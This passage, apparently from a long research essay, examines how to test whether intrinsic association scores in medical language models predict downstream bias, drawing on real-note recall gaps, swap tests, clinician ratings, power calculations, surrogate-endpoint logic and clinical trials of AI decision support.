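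Some of the stigmatizing sentences also changed the facts. One replaced "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" with a statement that the patient frequently overuses the drug and runs out early. A doctor might reasonably prescribe differently after reading that. A higher treatment score also means more care, which isn't always better.

The same study also had the models fill in a questionnaire designed for clinicians, with items such as "How much do you like this patient?" This is close to an intrinsic measure, since nobody needs a model to do that task. Stigmatizing language lowered these attitude scores in every model and every condition, but the models most and least affected were not the same for attitude as for treatment. Qwen and DeepSeek had the largest drops in treatment scores, while Gemini had the largest drop in attitude scores. GLM was the most stable on treatment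 and Claude on attitude. The team infers that a model's underlying representation of the patient deteriorates even when its decision stays fair, but a questionnaire can't establish that.

### Real notes

If doctors write about some groups with more suspicion than others, a model can treat those groups worse even if it ignores which group a patient belongs to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of notes about Black patients and 10% of notes about white patients contain language that doubts the patient, and that such language makes a model 20 percentage points less likely to recommend strong pain relief. Black patients would then get the recommendation 4 percentage points less often (20% of 20). A swap test would find no bias, because changing "Black" to "white" leaves the doubting language in place. Finding the gap requires comparing the model's recommendations across real patients'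 notes.

Few studies use such notes. Inside Precision Medicine reports that, according to a review in the journal *JAMA*, only one in 20 evaluations of language models for health care used real patient data. The published emergency study is a partial exception. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the study's cases were real.

Bias is hard to measure on real records because patients in different groups differ in health as well as in how a model treats them. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study by Xie and colleagues that found little intrinsic bias in a model called ClinicalBERT, but disparities when the model processed real records. The model's task was to extract the outcomes of patients with seizures, and the disparity was that patients with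 public insurance or from poorer areas had worse outcomes. The model may have reported a real difference correctly, so the disparity alone doesn't establish that the intrinsic score missed a downstream bias. Showing bias in the model would require evidence that it made more errors for some groups than for others.

### Open answers judged by clinicians

When a model writes a paragraph of advice, there is usually no answer key, so researchers ask people to judge it. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues at Google did this in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), using EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public gave 17,099 ratings, mainly of answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2.

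The amount of bias reported depended heavily on who was judging. On one set of 240 questions, physicians flagged 7.8% of answers as biased, equity experts flagged 22.0%, and members of the public flagged more than either group. Across all of EquityMedQA, however, physicians flagged slightly more than equity experts did (14.1% and 12.6%).

Most of the raters also missed a known error. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim about skin thickness in Black and white patients that Omiye and colleagues had found in other models, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth to check the ratings against and may have underestimated the bias.

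*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) used the same rating forms for GPT-4o's answers about patients near the end of life. Three palliative care physicians compared 84 pairs of answers to questions that differed only in the patient's age, ethnicity or diagnosis. On average, a physician saw bias in 26% of the pairs. At least two of the three saw it in 15%, and at least one saw it in 57%. Either of the last two figures could fairly be quoted as the rate of bias, depending on how many physicians must see bias for a pair to count.

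These numbers are close to what chance would produce. If three people each flagged a random 26% of pairs, the probability that at least one would flag a given pair is

1 − 0.74³ = 0.59

and the probability that at least two would is

3 × 0.26² × 0.74 + 0.26³ = 0.17.

The physicians agreed a little more than this suggests, because they were unanimous more often than chance would predict, but their agreement was still poor by the study's own statistics. An intrinsic score would be unlikely to predict which answers one of these physicians would flag, since even the other two physicians' flags barely predicted them.

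### Advice that a clinician sees

A biased recommendation harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model recommends a scan for 80 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women who all need one. If doctors order every recommended scan and also scan half of the remaining patients, 90 men and 85 women get one, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. If doctors instead order only recommended scans, and follow the recommendation for 90% of the men but 80% of the women, 72 men and 56 women get one, and the gap grows to 16 points.

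Doctors may struggle to correct some of a model's errors. Stigmatizing notes led the models to recommend less aggressive treatment, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such notes had the same effect on physicians. A doctor who reads the same note as the model could therefore find the model's biased recommendation reasonable.

Tests higher up the table can't show which of these would happen. Many of the researchers behind the emergency cases work at Mount Sinai, which says in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* that the team plans to pilot models in hospitals to measure their real-world impact. Trials in clinics are the most direct test, but also the slowest and most expensive.

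### Whether the same test gives the same result twice

A benchmark can predict results on a medical test only if those results are stable. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested the stability of language models' scores for psychiatric patients' risk of hospitalization. They invented 50 patients with 15 relevant characteristics each, then added up to 50 facts that should hardly matter, such as eye color or a liking for chocolate, five at a time. Four models scored every version five times under each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000 runs.

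The team requested the same score in four styles. They worded one prompt neutrally, asked for strict logic in another, emphasized the human consequences in a third, and told the model to act as a clinical expert in the fourth. For each version, they measured *instability*, the absolute difference between the average scores with and without the added facts.

In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, instability rose significantly at the usual 5% level as irrelevant facts accumulated, and eight met the team's stricter threshold. These results are more mixed than the abstract's report of a significant effect "across all models and prompts". GPT-4o mini was affected under every prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly affected under the neutral prompt but showed no rising trend under the logical one, so the conclusion about Claude could depend on which prompt was tested.

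The study also found that adding the first five facts caused the largest jump in instability. Some of that jump probably comes from how the team measured it. Suppose a model's score for one patient varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five runs then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 6.3. The absolute difference would average about 5 points even if the added facts had no effect, while the version without added facts has an instability of zero by definition. The rising trends are better evidence because they are based only on versions with added facts.

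Panda and colleagues measured how unstable individual scores were. They did not measure the instability of gaps between groups or test whether some groups' scores were less stable than others. The obesity study more directly suggests that a bias result can be unstable. The researchers asked models which of two children was at higher risk, then asked again after giving both children the same additional risk factor, such as too little sleep. This changed the answer in 52.4% of comparisons between urban and rural children, but in only 19.0% of those between low-income and high-income children. The answer also depended on where the model was developed, with Western models tending to choose the rural child and Chinese models the urban one.

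Running a test at temperature 0, as the stigma and palliative care studies did, removes most of the random variation but doesn't make the result reliable. A model may always give the same answer to a prompt but change that answer when the prompt is slightly reworded. Averaging repeated runs of the same prompt has the same limitation, so researchers also need to vary the wording.

### Why an unstable yardstick defeats any score

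By the formula for noisy measures given earlier, even an intrinsic score that tracked a model's true downstream bias perfectly would correlate with the measured bias only at the square root of the yardstick's reliability. The maximum correlation is therefore √0.5, or about 0.71, if half of the variation in the yardstick is noise, and 0.5 if three quarters is noise.

Bias yardsticks are likely to be noisier than performance yardsticks taken from the same test. For example, if models' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and their true gap between women and men varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, a random error of 1 point in every accuracy figure would obscure differences in the gap much more than differences in accuracy.

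1. The variance of true accuracy is 100 and the variance of the error is 1, so accuracy has a reliability of 100/101, or 0.99.
2. The gap is the difference between two accuracy figures, so it contains both errors and has an error variance of 2.
3. The variance of the true gap is 1, so the gap has a reliability of 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33.
4. The highest correlation that a perfect score could reach is √0.99 with accuracy, or almost 1, and √0.33 with the gap, or 0.58.

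Noise in the downstream test is one reason to expect weak correlations between intrinsic scores and downstream bias, even if a model's associations do affect patients. But a hospital still can't rely on intrinsic scores when nobody has been able to measure their link to downstream bias. Researchers can correct for the noise, but only after repeating the downstream test often enough to measure it.

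### Applying the sceptics' rule to every test

Sceptics reject association scores as evidence about patients unless somebody has shown that the scores predict patient outcomes. By that rule, a swap test on invented cases needs the same validation. Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* that the choice of data, tasks and metrics in medical benchmarks can lead to misleading conclusions about how models will perform in real use.

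In their systematic review, Omar, Sorin and colleagues counted 22 of 24 studies as finding bias, but they warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published. Their count of racial bias, ten of 11 studies, is also hard to reconcile with their table, which lists two studies that found no significant racial or ethnic bias. If nearly every published test finds bias, a positive result is little help in judging whether one model is worse than another.

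In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example of validating a written test. They rewrote 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, in more and less medically literate language, to make 4,320 prompts. Five models gave slightly less complete answers to the less literate versions. They then collected 300 real posts from people seeking medical help online and compared how the models ranked on the posts and on the written prompts. The two rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.87, depending on the measure.

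That is encouraging, but with only ten data points (five models in two languages), the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.15 to 0.93. More importantly, the comparison used each model's overall scores, not the difference between its answers to more and less literate questions. The comparison therefore supports the written test as a measure of performance, but does not test whether it measures bias. Xu and colleagues say that their results are not direct evidence of clinical harm.

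Defenders of swap tests reasonably reply that these tests at least record a decision. For an association to harm a patient, it has to change the model's output, the output has to change what a clinician does, and the clinician's action has to affect the patient's health. A swap test measures the first of these steps, though often for an invented patient, while an association score measures none of them. The sceptics' rule still applies to both, but a swap test needs fewer further assumptions.

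The reply is more convincing when a model fails the test than when it passes. If a model recommends less pain relief when a note says "woman" instead of "man", the hospital knows which decision is affected and for whom, and can act on it. But a model whose recommendation stays the same may still do worse for women because of how doctors describe them.

### Matching the test to the use

The right test depends on what the model will do. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) sorts medical uses into four levels: giving information, transforming or combining it, supporting decisions, and acting as a supervised agent. It argues that evaluators should choose measures that suit the actions and risks at each level. Open answers are the natural test for a chatbot that answers patients' questions, even though raters disagree about them. Diagnoses made from real notes are a much better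 test for a model that suggests diagnoses to doctors.

The recall gap on real notes is the best yardstick available without a trial for judging whether intrinsic scores predict bias in diagnosis. It includes the effect of how doctors describe their patients, and it counts errors instead of treating every difference as a fault. Its main weakness is that the recorded diagnoses may themselves be biased, so researchers need to confirm some of them independently. A swap test on the same notes would help show how much of the gap comes from the patient's stated group. Running both tests with several prompts would show whether either result is stable enough for intrinsic scores to predict.

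A result for diagnosis may not carry over to treatment. In the Chinese study described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that the type and amount of bias varied by clinical task. Qwen's answers, for example, suggested that women needed less pain medication. A hospital that plans to use a model for pain relief should therefore test it on those decisions.

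## What study would settle the question

None of the medical studies described so far measured both intrinsic scores and recall gaps on real notes across a set of unrelated models. A study that did would test whether intrinsic scores rank models correctly. Different experiments would be needed to show where a single model makes its errors or whether lowering a score helps patients.

### Ranking: a panel of unrelated models

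The researchers would choose the models, one intrinsic score and one yardstick before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could try several intrinsic scores and report only the one that works. If ten unrelated scores all predict nothing, the probability that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the surname study, for example, Abdullah X ran an exploratory round of 5,180 prompts, then fixed the prompts, models and analysis plan and recorded digital fingerprints of them. The final estimates excluded the exploratory round.

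The number of models depends on how weak a correlation the study should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r,

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z]² + 3

where z is Fisher's conversion of r, described earlier. The middle column below shows how often the model with the lower intrinsic score, in a random pair, would also be the less biased one downstream.

| True correlation | Correct choices between two models | Independent models needed |
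|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 85 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 194 |

CLIMB's 13 models would have been enough to detect only a correlation of about 0.7 or stronger, and only if the models had been independent and the measurements free of noise.

Measurement noise sharply increases the number of models the study needs. If the true correlation is 0.7, the intrinsic score has a reliability of 0.6 and the recall gap has a reliability of 0.4, the expected observed correlation is 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.34, and the study would need about 64 models instead of 13. Researchers who know both reliabilities can reverse the calculation and recover 0.7, but this also widens the confidence interval. With 64 models, an interval of 0.11 to 0.54 becomes 0.22 to 1.11, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1, so measuring both quantities more reliably is better than correcting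 for noise afterwards.

Related models are a further problem. Suppose a panel has 40 models in ten families of four, and the correlation between members of a family is 0.7 on each measure. By a standard approximation, the panel contains about as much information as

40 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 16 independent models,

which is enough to detect a correlation of 0.65 but not 0.5. Taking one model from each developer would help, though even unrelated developers train on much of the same web text. There may not be 85 capable models from unrelated developers, so a correlation of 0.3 could be real and still be out of reach. That matters little to a hospital, which would choose wrongly 40% of the time if it relied on such a score.

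Existing studies could supply some of the downstream results. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review that had found 41,143 records by June 2026, with submission expected in late November. Researchers could calculate intrinsic scores for the open models in those studies. But the studies use different tests, so pooling their results would make the downstream measure noisier.

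### How a study could show that there is no useful link

To show that any link is too weak to matter, sceptics need an equivalence test, like the one in the surname study, and not just a non-significant correlation. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a result passes such a test at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside limits chosen in advance. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a practical guide that covers correlations as well as averages.

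For ranking, ±0.3 is a reasonable limit because a weaker correlation would barely improve a hospital's choices. A study with fewer than 32 independent models could not show that the correlation is within that limit, even if it observed a correlation of zero. With eight models, the number in the surname study, an observed correlation of zero would rule out only correlations stronger than about 0.63. A study would need about 92 models to have an 80% chance of showing that the correlation is within ±0.3 if its true value is zero. Sceptics could reasonably settle for showing that the correlation is below 0.3, without ruling out strong negative values, which would take about 68 models.

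These are approximations. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports that the usual test for correlations doesn't keep to its stated error rate when samples and limits are small. Measurement noise also makes it easier to wrongly conclude that there is no link. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.61 would appear as 0.3. The researchers should therefore set the limit for the true correlation and adjust it for noise before testing.

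### Location: many diseases within each model

Researchers can test whether a model's errors fall where its associations predict by treating each disease as a data point. For each disease, they would compare how strongly the model associates it with men or women to the model's recall gap between male and female patients. This design can work with few models, but it needs many patients because the recall gap for a single disease is noisy.

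The table shows the trade-off under invented but plausible assumptions: average recall is 75%, the true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across diseases, and their true correlation with an error-free association score is 0.5.

| True cases per sex for each disease | Reliability of the measured gaps | Diseases needed | Total true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 291 | 29,100 |
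| 200 | 0.32 | 95 | 38,000 |
| 800 | 0.66 | 45 | 72,000 |

Studying more diseases is more efficient than measuring a few precisely. But diseases, like models, are not independent of each other. Hypertension and heart failure often occur in the same patients, so a study of 95 diseases might provide only as much information as a study of far fewer independent ones.

A positive correlation would not show that the model's associations contributed to its errors. The study could also test whether two other measures predict those errors equally well. One is the share of men among patients in the task's training notes, since Steed and colleagues found that a similar figure explained almost all of the apparent link in their occupation data. The other is a second model's association scores. If model B's associations predict model A's errors as well as model A's own do, the scores probably reflect something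 about the diseases, such as how clearly doctors describe them in women, rather than a fault particular to model A.

Developers would also want to know how many real gaps they would find by using the scores to choose which pairs to test. In the earlier example, ten of 100 pairs of disease and group have real gaps, and the developer can test 20. Random selection would find four or more of those gaps about 11% of the time, so finding four with the scores in one trial would be weak evidence that the scores help. Finding six would be stronger evidence, because random selection would find six or more only 0.4% of the time.

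### Repair: one association at several strengths

To test whether changing a model's associations would reduce its bias on medical tasks, researchers need to change one association and leave everything else alone. They could train five versions of one open model on short texts about people with hypertension, varying the ratio of men to women from one to one up to nine to one. They would then fine-tune every version on the same hospital notes and measure the gap between men and women in recall for hypertension. If associations cause missed diagnoses, the gap should grow as the ratio rises.

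The texts should mention who has hypertension without describing its symptoms or treatment. If the researchers instead changed the share of men in the clinical notes, the model would have fewer examples of hypertension in women to learn from, and that shortage might explain a larger recall gap. A second disease, which the texts never mention, would serve as a control, and its recall gap should stay the same.

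Overall accuracy also has to stay about the same, because a version that misses nearly every case has almost no gap. The researchers could require each version's total recall to be within one percentage point of the original's and confirm this with an equivalence test. Training each version several times from different random starting points would show how much the gap varies by chance.

Running all versions on the same patients greatly reduces the number of patients needed. Suppose there are 1,000 true cases in each sex and recall is 75%. Testing two versions on different patients would reliably detect only changes of about 7.7 points or more in the recall gap between the sexes. Using the same patients would lower that threshold to about 3.1 points if the versions disagreed on 6% of them. Detecting a 1-point change would still take about 9,400 true cases per sex.

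An equivalence test can also show that a repair makes too little difference to matter. Suppose doctors decide that a change of less than 2 points in the recall gap is negligible, and the observed change is 0.3 points. With 1,000 cases per sex, the 90% interval runs from −1.5 to 2.1, which is inconclusive because it extends past 2. With 2,000 cases per sex, it runs from about −1.0 to 1.6, so the researchers can conclude that any effect is negligible by the doctors' standard.

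### Why a correlation doesn't justify repair by score

Drug trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure, instead of the outcome that matters to patients, such as stroke. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, warn that surrogates can mislead about a treatment's benefits and provide limited information about its harms. A developer who lowers an association score hoping to narrow a recall gap is using the score as a surrogate endpoint.

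The best-known failure concerns extra heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives, and randomized only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed in an initial phase. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). A doctor who checked only the heart recordings would have judged the treatment a success because the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they more than doubled the death rate.

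In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, a valid surrogate is one for which a test of the treatment's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of its effect on the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions that researchers use to check this. Applied to debiasing, they are:

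1. The repair narrows the recall gap.
2. The repair lowers the association score.
3. The association score and the recall gap are correlated.
4. After the analysis accounts for the association score, the repair has no further effect on the recall gap.

Most research on intrinsic scores concerns only the third condition. Steed and colleagues' experiments met the second and third but essentially failed the first. The fourth condition requires the whole benefit to come through the score. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. But a small study can also meet it too easily, because it may have too little data to detect a further effect.

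Later methods measure how well the surrogate predicts the outcome at two levels: whether patients with a worse surrogate have worse outcomes, and whether, across trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Weir and Taylor quote guidance from NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, that patient-level association alone is not sufficient. For language models, each debiasing method would take the place of a trial. Researchers would apply perhaps 20 of them and check whether those that lower the benchmark score most also narrow the recall gap most.

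This would also let them calculate a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that reliably predicts some improvement in the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each 10% cut in the association score narrows the recall gap by 0.3 points on average, and that the result of a new repair usually falls within 1.5 points of the prediction. A developer would have to cut the score by more than 50% to be confident of any benefit. Developers would find such a threshold far more useful than another correlation between models.

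### From old notes to patient care

The experiments above can all use existing hospital records, provided that the researchers check the diagnoses. In the invented town described earlier, doctors diagnosed 90 of 100 sick men but only 60 of 100 sick women. A model that finds exactly the recorded cases would appear to have 100% recall in both sexes, but its true recall would be 90% in men and 60% in women. Checking the recorded cases would not reveal this, so the researchers also have to look for the disease in patients without a recorded diagnosis.

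*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with new patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, research staff offered malaria tests to all patients with relevant symptoms, even if the doctor hadn't ordered one. They did the same for anemia in adults. These results don't depend on whom the doctor suspected of being ill, so such a study could compare true recall in women and men. The third test, for urinary infections, covered only women and girls, so it can't be used for that comparison.

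The next step is to run the model on current records in a working hospital without showing anyone its advice. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, did this as part of a larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Its tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and show a green, yellow or red alert. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which logged the alerts without displaying them. A hospital could compare such hidden alerts with confirmed errors to see whether the model misses more errors in women than in men, before its advice affects anyone.

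A randomized trial is needed to show what clinicians do with the advice, because in a silent run they never see it. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 patient visits. In the visits that independent physicians rated, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The team included staff from Penda and OpenAI, which funded the research. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but their headline results combine all patients, so they don't show whether the tool helped women as much as men.

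A later trial at the same chain focused on patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinicians and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not significant. The published subgroup results cover age, weekday or weekend, day or night, and type of condition, but not sex, although the trial recorded it and 56% of the patients were female.

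The trial would have been too small anyway to show much about whether the tool's effect differs between women and men. The team planned about 9,000 visits to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a difference in effect between the sexes requires about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size, because the estimate for each sex uses only half the patients and both estimates contain error. Detecting a benefit one percentage point larger in men would therefore take about 36,000 visits, and detecting one half a point larger would take about 144,000.

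Errors in care are much more common than treatment failures, so researchers would need fewer patients to compare groups if they counted errors. But errors are harder to judge. When two physicians rated the same visit in Korom and colleagues' study, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Nigeria, academic physicians who read the notes preferred the care plans that health workers had revised with a language model's help, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. A bias study that relied on notes could be misleading in the same way, particularly if clinicians record less about some groups.

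Trials should also report how often clinicians follow the advice, broken down by patient group. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. If they ignored it more often for women than for men, a model with no recall gap could still lead to unequal care. The researchers already had the records needed to check this.

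None of these three studies scored the model's associations, so they don't test intrinsic scores. A trial of one model couldn't test the ranking claim either, because it provides only one data point. Trials are better suited to checking whether a recall gap on old notes predicts unequal care. If it does, researchers can measure that gap, which costs less than running trials, in the large panels of models needed to test the ranking claim.

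### Whether the score adds anything to a swap test

An intrinsic score could predict the recall gap and still be unnecessary, because developers can run a patient swap test on invented cases with similar effort, and its result concerns an actual decision. Every study proposed here should therefore include a swap test and check how much better the two measures together predict the gap than the swap test does alone.

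For two predictors, the share of variation in the recall gap that they jointly explain is

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) ÷ (1 − c²)

where a is the swap test's correlation with the recall gap, b is the intrinsic score's, and c is the correlation between the two tests. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. The swap test alone explains 0.6², or 36%. If c is 0.5, the two together also explain (0.36 + 0.09 − 0.18) ÷ 0.75, or 36%, so the intrinsic score adds nothing. If c is 0, they explain 45%. Intrinsic scores are therefore most valuable where they disagree with the swap test and turn out to be right.

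That seems most likely early in development, when a model can't yet follow instructions well enough to take a clinical test. It is also possible for rare diseases that nobody has written good cases for. But the emergency medicine study showed that a model can write cases for a swap test, so the advantage in coverage may be small. For a hospital with a finished model, the swap test is the obvious place to start, and anyone who proposes an intrinsic score as well should show what it adds.

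### Results that should change minds

| Claim | Should persuade sceptics | Should persuade defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A clear positive correlation in a panel of unrelated models, repeated in a second panel | A true correlation shown to be below 0.3, with noise taken into account |
| Location | A model's own associations find its gaps better than patient numbers or another model's associations do | They do no better, in a study large enough to detect a useful advantage |
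| Repair | The recall gap narrows steadily as the association weakens, while accuracy holds | The change in the gap is shown to be negligible at every strength |

A result on one row shouldn't be treated as settling another. For example, a consistent effect in the repair experiment would show that associations can cause missed diagnoses, but the effect might be too small to explain the differences between products.

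The ranking result would also go out of date first. The Kenyan trial tested a 2025 version of GPT-4o, and its researchers call the findings a benchmark for their time because newer models may behave differently. A panel study would need repeating as training methods change, so the researchers should publish its tests in a form others can run on new models. The repair experiment's result may stay valid for longer if the same relationship appears in several kinds of model.
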